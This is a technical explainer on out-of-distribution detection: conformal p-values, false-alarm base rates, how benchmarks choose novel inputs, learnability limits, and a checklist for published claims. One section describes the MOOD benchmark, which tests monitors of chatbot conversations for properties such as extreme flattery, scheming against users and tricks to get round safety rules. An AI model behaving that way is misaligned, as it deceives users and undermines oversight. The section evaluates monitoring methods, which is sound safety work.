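If the hospital flags every scan with a p-value of 0.05 or less, it flags only the last two. The lowest possible p-value with this calibration set is 1/21, so the hospital would need at least 99 calibration scans to set a false alarm rate of 1%.

According to *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021), the formula guarantees that, for any number t between 0 and 1, a familiar input has a probability of at most t of getting a p-value of t or less. This holds for any novelty score and any distribution of familiar data. It mainly requires the calibration inputs and the new input to be exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to arrive in any order (*ConfHit*, 2026). Independent draws from one source meet this condition. If the hospital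 calibrates in summer and its winter patients are sicker, the condition fails, and the false alarm rate may rise well above 5%.

The guarantee covers only familiar inputs, so calibration can't make a bad score useful. Suppose the hospital used a random number as its novelty score. The p-values would still be valid, and the system would flag 5% of familiar scans as intended, but it would also flag only 5% of novel ones.

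The guarantee is also an average over all the calibration sets that the hospital might have collected. With the one set it has, the false alarm rate may be higher or lower than intended. If the scores are continuous and the intended rate is α, the actual rate follows a Beta distribution with parameters ℓ and n + 1 − ℓ, where ℓ is (n + 1)α rounded down. The table shows how often, under this distribution, a hospital's actual rate would be much higher than α.

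| Calibration scans | Intended false alarm rate | Chance that the actual rate is over 1.5 times as high |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 6% |
| 100 | 1% | 22% |
| 1,600 | 10% | less than 0.01% |
| 1,600 | 1% | 3% |

A lower false alarm rate requires more calibration data because the threshold then depends on only the few highest calibration scores. The guarantee on this rate holds on average over possible calibration sets. For hospitals that want it to hold for the particular set they use, Bates and colleagues offer a correction that raises each p-value enough to ensure this with a chosen confidence, such as 90%. With 1,000 calibration inputs, a p-value of 0.025 becomes about 0.038. These higher p-values make the system miss more novel inputs.

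Fisher's test, a standard way to combine the p-values of a whole batch, assumes that they are independent, but conformal p-values all depend on the same calibration set. If the batch is three times as large as the calibration set and both are large, a test designed to raise a false alarm on 5% of entirely familiar batches raises one on 20.5%. For the worst tenth of calibration sets, the rate is about 72% or more. Bates and colleagues provide a corrected version of the test.

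### How many alarms are correct?

The share of alarms that are correct depends on the base rate (how common novel inputs are) as well as the detector's error rates, so a false alarm rate of 5% doesn't mean that 95% of alarms are correct. Suppose 100 of 10,000 inputs are novel. The table compares two detectors that both wrongly flag 5% of familiar inputs. The first catches 95% of novel inputs. The second has an FPR@95 of 60%, so it accepts 60% of novel inputs as familiar and catches the other 40%.

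| | Catches 95% of novel inputs | FPR@95 of 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Novel inputs flagged | 95 | 40 |
| Familiar inputs flagged | 495 | 495 |
| Total flags | 590 | 535 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 16% | 7% |
| Novel inputs accepted | 5 | 60 |

Li and colleagues found average figures above 60% for four common scores computed from a classifier's outputs, so the weaker detector is not unusually bad.

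In general, if π is the share of inputs that are novel, d the share of novel inputs caught, and f the false alarm rate, then

share of flags that are correct = πd / [πd + (1 − π)f]

If half the inputs were novel, 95% of the better detector's flags would be correct. A test with equal numbers of familiar and novel inputs can therefore make a detector look much more useful than it will be in a hospital where novelty is rare. AUROC and FPR@95 don't show this problem because neither depends on the base rate. The better detector's false alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to just under 1% for half its flags to be correct when 1% of inputs are novel.

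A p-value is therefore not the probability that an input is familiar. If the better detector flags inputs with p-values of 0.05 or less, 84% of the flagged inputs are familiar.

Whether 16% is good enough depends on what has to happen after each alarm. A radiologist can find 95 of the 100 novel scans by reading the 590 flagged ones, which are 6% of the total, and that may be well worth the time. The same detector would be unacceptable if every flag shut down the scanner until an engineer had checked it.

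A hospital that cares mainly about wasted alarms can directly limit their share of all alarms with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. The procedure sorts the p-values of the m inputs from lowest to highest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most kα/m, and flags the k inputs with the lowest p-values. On average, at most a share α of the flagged inputs are familiar. Bates and colleagues prove that this holds for conformal p-values, even though the p-values are all computed from the same calibration set.

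The procedure sets a strict threshold when novelty is rare. With 10,000 inputs and α at 10%, the hospital can flag 100 scans only if each has a p-value of 0.001 or less. With 999 calibration scans, 0.001 is the lowest possible p-value, so at least 100 scans must score above the entire calibration set. About ten familiar scans will do so by chance, so about 90 of the 100 novel scans must too. If only 60 do, the procedure will probably flag nothing. With 9,999 calibration scans, the lowest possible p-value is 0.0001, and ten scans scoring above the entire set would be enough for the procedure to flag them.

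### The novel pool becomes the definition

Testers can determine a detector's false alarm rate from familiar data alone, but they need examples of novel inputs to measure how many it catches. Those examples then define "novel" in the reported result, even if the paper's introduction defines it differently.

The choice of examples matters a lot. In the experiment mentioned earlier, Li and colleagues gave a network an extra class for everything unfamiliar, with cups and skyscrapers as the examples. The network recognized bottles as unfamiliar but did badly on hamsters.

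Whether the extra class appears to work depends on which categories the tester puts in the novel pool. Suppose the network catches 90% of bottles and 20% of hamsters (both figures are invented). A tester who used only bottles would conclude that the extra class works, while one who used only hamsters would conclude that it doesn't. A pool with nine bottles for every hamster gives a detection rate of 83%, and a pool with nine hamsters for every bottle gives 27%. Neither rate describes how well the network detects new categories in general.

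The choice of pool can also determine which method seems best. Li and colleagues made a simple detector by adding a Mahalanobis distance to a softmax score. For some networks, it detected images of textures better than either part alone. It had no clear advantage on photographs of plants and animals or on ImageNet-OOD, so a paper that tested only on textures could have presented it as an advance.

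Some benchmarks choose their novel inputs by how models respond to them. *OODBench* argues that nobody can list the categories missing from the training data of a model trained on the web, so it uses photographs of common things. It counts an object as out-of-distribution if the object has little to do with the photograph's main subject or appears in an unusual form. A cup half hidden at the edge of a street scene might qualify. *OODBench* finds these objects using several networks that score how well an image matches a caption. Objects that all the networks flagged became the hard cases, those that only some flagged became the easier ones, and people checked the results.

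In practice, "novel" in *OODBench* means "poorly matched to its caption by several existing networks." This may be a sensible target for a safety test, but *OODBench* also cites other models' lower scores on these images as evidence that the images are out-of-distribution. Some of that drop comes from the selection, because images that are hard for several networks tend to be hard for others trained on similar data. The lower scores show that current models struggle with objects of this kind, but not that the objects were missing from their training.

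### Auditing the novel examples

A tester who claims that a property is absent from the training data can check that claim. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) did this in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* for MOOD, a benchmark for programs that monitor conversations with chatbots. Each of its test sets consists of conversations with a supposedly new property, such as extreme flattery of the user.

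Feng and colleagues wrote down each property as a set of rules. They then had a language model judge whether each conversation in a sample from the training and test data satisfied the rules. The monitors' training data had two parts, one labelled safe or unsafe and the other made up of general instructions. The table shows four of the eight properties.

| Property said to be new | Matches in safety training data | Matches in instruction data | Matches in test data |
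|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme flattery | 0.3% | 0.7% | 100% |
| Scheming against the user | 0.4% | 0.1% | 100% |
| Tricks to get round safety rules | 2.9% | 4.0% | 98.0% |
| Attempts to control the user | 7.8% | 0.0% | 92.8% |

A high match rate in the training data would mean that the property isn't new, and a low match rate in the test set would mean that many test conversations don't have it.

The paper describes the matches in training as usually below 1% and mostly judge errors. Across all eight properties, 10 of the 16 training figures are below 1%. The figure of 7.8% is harder to dismiss, because if it held for all 85,164 conversations in the safety data, the judge would flag about 6,600 of them as attempts to control the user. People would have to read a sample of the matches to find out how many are real, since even a few hundred real examples could teach a monitor to recognise the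 property.

The researchers also checked whether a monitor could detect the test conversations from superficial features. They compared the number of tokens in each conversation and its reading level, estimated with a standard formula. The test and training data overlapped considerably on both, so neither length nor complexity is enough to identify the test conversations. A monitor could still use other cues. For example, the conversations in one test set all contain insecure computer code, and the judge checked the training data only for insecure code. If the training data contain little code of any kind, a monitor could flag this test set simply for containing code.

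The audit measures novelty against the monitors' training data. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that the test conversations may not be new to the underlying language models, which first trained on a much larger collection of text. They argue that a monitor learns what counts as unsafe mainly from the later training, which they controlled. They therefore make the narrower claim that the properties are new to the monitor's safety training, rather than to the model.

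The hospital could check for its unknown disease in the same way, by asking radiologists to look for it in a sample of the training scans. But a sample can only rule out common properties. If the radiologists read 300 scans and find no cases, the disease could still be present in 1% of the training data, or 1,000 scans out of 100,000, because a sample that size would miss it 5% of the time. They would almost certainly miss a disease that appeared in only three of the training scans. To show that a disease is absent, the hospital would have to search every record.

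### Can a detector learn from familiar data alone?

Calibration limits false alarms without any knowledge of what novel inputs look like. A similar guarantee about missed novel inputs is provably impossible without some assumption about those inputs.

*Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) applies the theory used for ordinary learning problems to the detection of novel inputs. In an extended version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), a learner receives examples only from a familiar source, then has to classify a mixture of familiar and novel inputs. The familiar and novel sources are an unknown pair from a known collection of possible pairs. Detection is learnable for that collection if some algorithm's error approaches the lowest achievable error as the number of examples grows, at a rate that applies to every pair.

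If the collection contains every possible pair, detection is not learnable. One reason is that sources can overlap. For example, two machines can produce scans of the same brightness. If half of the scans are from the new machine, the best rule is to flag any brightness above 0.5, but if 1% are, the best threshold is about 5.1. The old machine's scans are the same in both cases, so a learner that has only those scans cannot determine which threshold to use.

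Fang and colleagues prove that even without the overlap, detection is still not learnable in general if the learner chooses from rules of limited complexity, although the same limit makes ordinary classification learnable. They prove corresponding results for AUROC. Garov and Chaudhuri, in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025), show that the problem remains even when the learner may use any rule.

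A simplified version of their argument uses two imaginary scanners:

- Scanner A produces every brightness between 0 and 1, and novel scans fall outside that range.
- Scanner B produces only the values on a list of 10^18 numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, and novel scans fall in the gaps between them.

Familiar and novel scans never overlap in either case. After a million familiar scans, a learner has a million different values between 0 and 1, and they look the same whichever scanner produced them. If the learner accepts the whole range, it is right about scanner A but misses every novel scan from scanner B. If it accepts only the values it has seen, it will flag almost every new familiar scan from either machine. Collecting more scans doesn't help, because however many the learner collects, a long enough list would still make the two scanners look the same.

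Accepting only part of the range doesn't help either. Let α be the share of scans that are novel, and suppose the learner accepts a share q of the range. It then wrongly flags a share 1 − q of the familiar scans from either machine, which adds (1 − α)(1 − q) to its error. With scanner B, it also misses a share q of the novel scans, so its total error is about (1 − α)(1 − q) + αq. If fewer than half of the scans are novel, this total is lowest when the learner accepts the whole range (q = 1). Its error on scanner B is then α, the same as that of a system that never flags a scan.

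Garov and Chaudhuri prove that no learner can guarantee an expected error below α(1 − α) on every pair of sources that don't overlap. If 1% of scans are novel, that limit is 0.99%, just below the 1% error of a system that never raises an alarm.

### Assumptions that make detection possible

Garov and Chaudhuri distinguish two guarantees to find out which assumptions would be enough. Under the stronger, uniform guarantee, the number of familiar examples the learner needs for a given accuracy can be fixed in advance for any pair of sources. Under the weaker, non-uniform guarantee, the learner always stops eventually with a rule that is probably accurate enough, but the number of examples it needs depends on the sources, and no single limit applies to all of them.

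| Assumption about the sources | Weaker guarantee | Stronger guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| They never produce the same input | no | no |
| A known minimum distance separates them | yes | if the familiar inputs lie in a region of known maximum size |
| They never overlap, and there is a known limit on how sharply the density of one of them can change | yes | if the familiar inputs lie in a region of known maximum size |
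| They never overlap, and the familiar region is convex | no | no |
| They never overlap, the familiar region is convex, and the familiar source has a density | yes | no |

The entries for convex regions apply to inputs with two or more dimensions. "No" means the assumption isn't enough in general, although detection may be possible for particular sources.

When a minimum distance separates the sources, the learner can use that distance as the threshold for the nearest-neighbour rule, accepting any input closer than that to a familiar example. It will never accept a novel input, because none can be that close to a familiar one. Its only errors are false alarms, which become rarer as more examples fill in the familiar region. Scanner B has no such minimum distance, because its gaps can be arbitrarily narrow.

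If the familiar region also has a known maximum size, a limited number of balls can cover it, so the learner can calculate in advance how many examples are enough. But that number may be too large to be practical. If covering the region takes ten balls along each feature, three features need about a thousand balls, and a hundred features could need 10^100.

Convexity alone is not enough, and the convex hull had the same problem. Suppose nearly all familiar inputs lie exactly on the edge of a disc. The hull of any finite number of them is a polygon that touches the edge only at its corners, so it will miss almost every new input from the familiar source. Requiring that source to have a density rules this out, because the edge has no area and the inputs then can't be concentrated there.

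Fang and colleagues also found that, for sources that never overlap and rules that a standard fully connected neural network can represent, detection is learnable if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet that condition, but the number of possible small greyscale images, given earlier as 10^24,082, is so large that the result may be of little practical help. Overall, they conclude that nobody should expect one detection algorithm to work everywhere.

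These are worst-case results, and novel diseases in real scans don't lie in gaps of 10^−18. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors may do well in practice because real data, and the benchmarks built from them, have convenient properties such as clear separation. That is plausible for telling cat photos from chest X-rays. But a new disease that looks like pneumonia may be at almost zero distance from it in the classifier's feature space, and then the guarantee based on a minimum distance doesn't apply. An engineer who claims that a detector provably catches novel inputs should be able to state the minimum distance the proof assumes and give evidence for it.

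### A checklist for published claims

A paper or a company may claim that a model handled, failed on or detected something novel. The questions below cover the main ways such a claim can go wrong, with a sign of each to look for.

| Question | Failure if the answer is no | Visible sign |
|---|---|---|
| Does the claim state what the input is new to? | The input is new to the last stage of training but familiar from an earlier one | The word "unseen" appears with no data set named |
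| Does it state which kind of difference counts? | Readers apply a result about new scanners to new diseases | "Out-of-distribution" appears without examples |
| Did anyone look for the supposedly new property in the training data? | The model had already learned it | The only evidence is a recent date or the lack of an exact match |
| Do the familiar and novel inputs differ only in the relevant way? | The detector responds to the camera, the length or the format | The two pools come from different sources, and nobody tested a trivial detector |
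| Did the tester choose the novel inputs without using similar models? | The selection itself produces some of the drop in performance | The test keeps only inputs that earlier models got wrong |
| Does the result hold for several kinds of novelty? | The detector works on bottles and misses hamsters | The paper reports a single pool or only an average |
| Did the threshold come from separate familiar data, and enough of them? | The real false alarm rate is higher than the stated one | The paper doesn't give the size of the calibration set, or the tester tuned the threshold on the test data |
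| Does the claim allow for how rare novel inputs are? | Most alarms are false | The paper reports only AUROC or FPR@95, or half of its test inputs are novel |
| Did the tester compare familiar inputs of equal difficulty? | The task was hard for some other reason, such as a lack of memory | There is no familiar version of the task, or the software around the model changed between tests |
| Does any guarantee come with an assumption about the novel inputs? | The guarantee covers false alarms and not misses | The word "provable" appears without a condition on the novel data |
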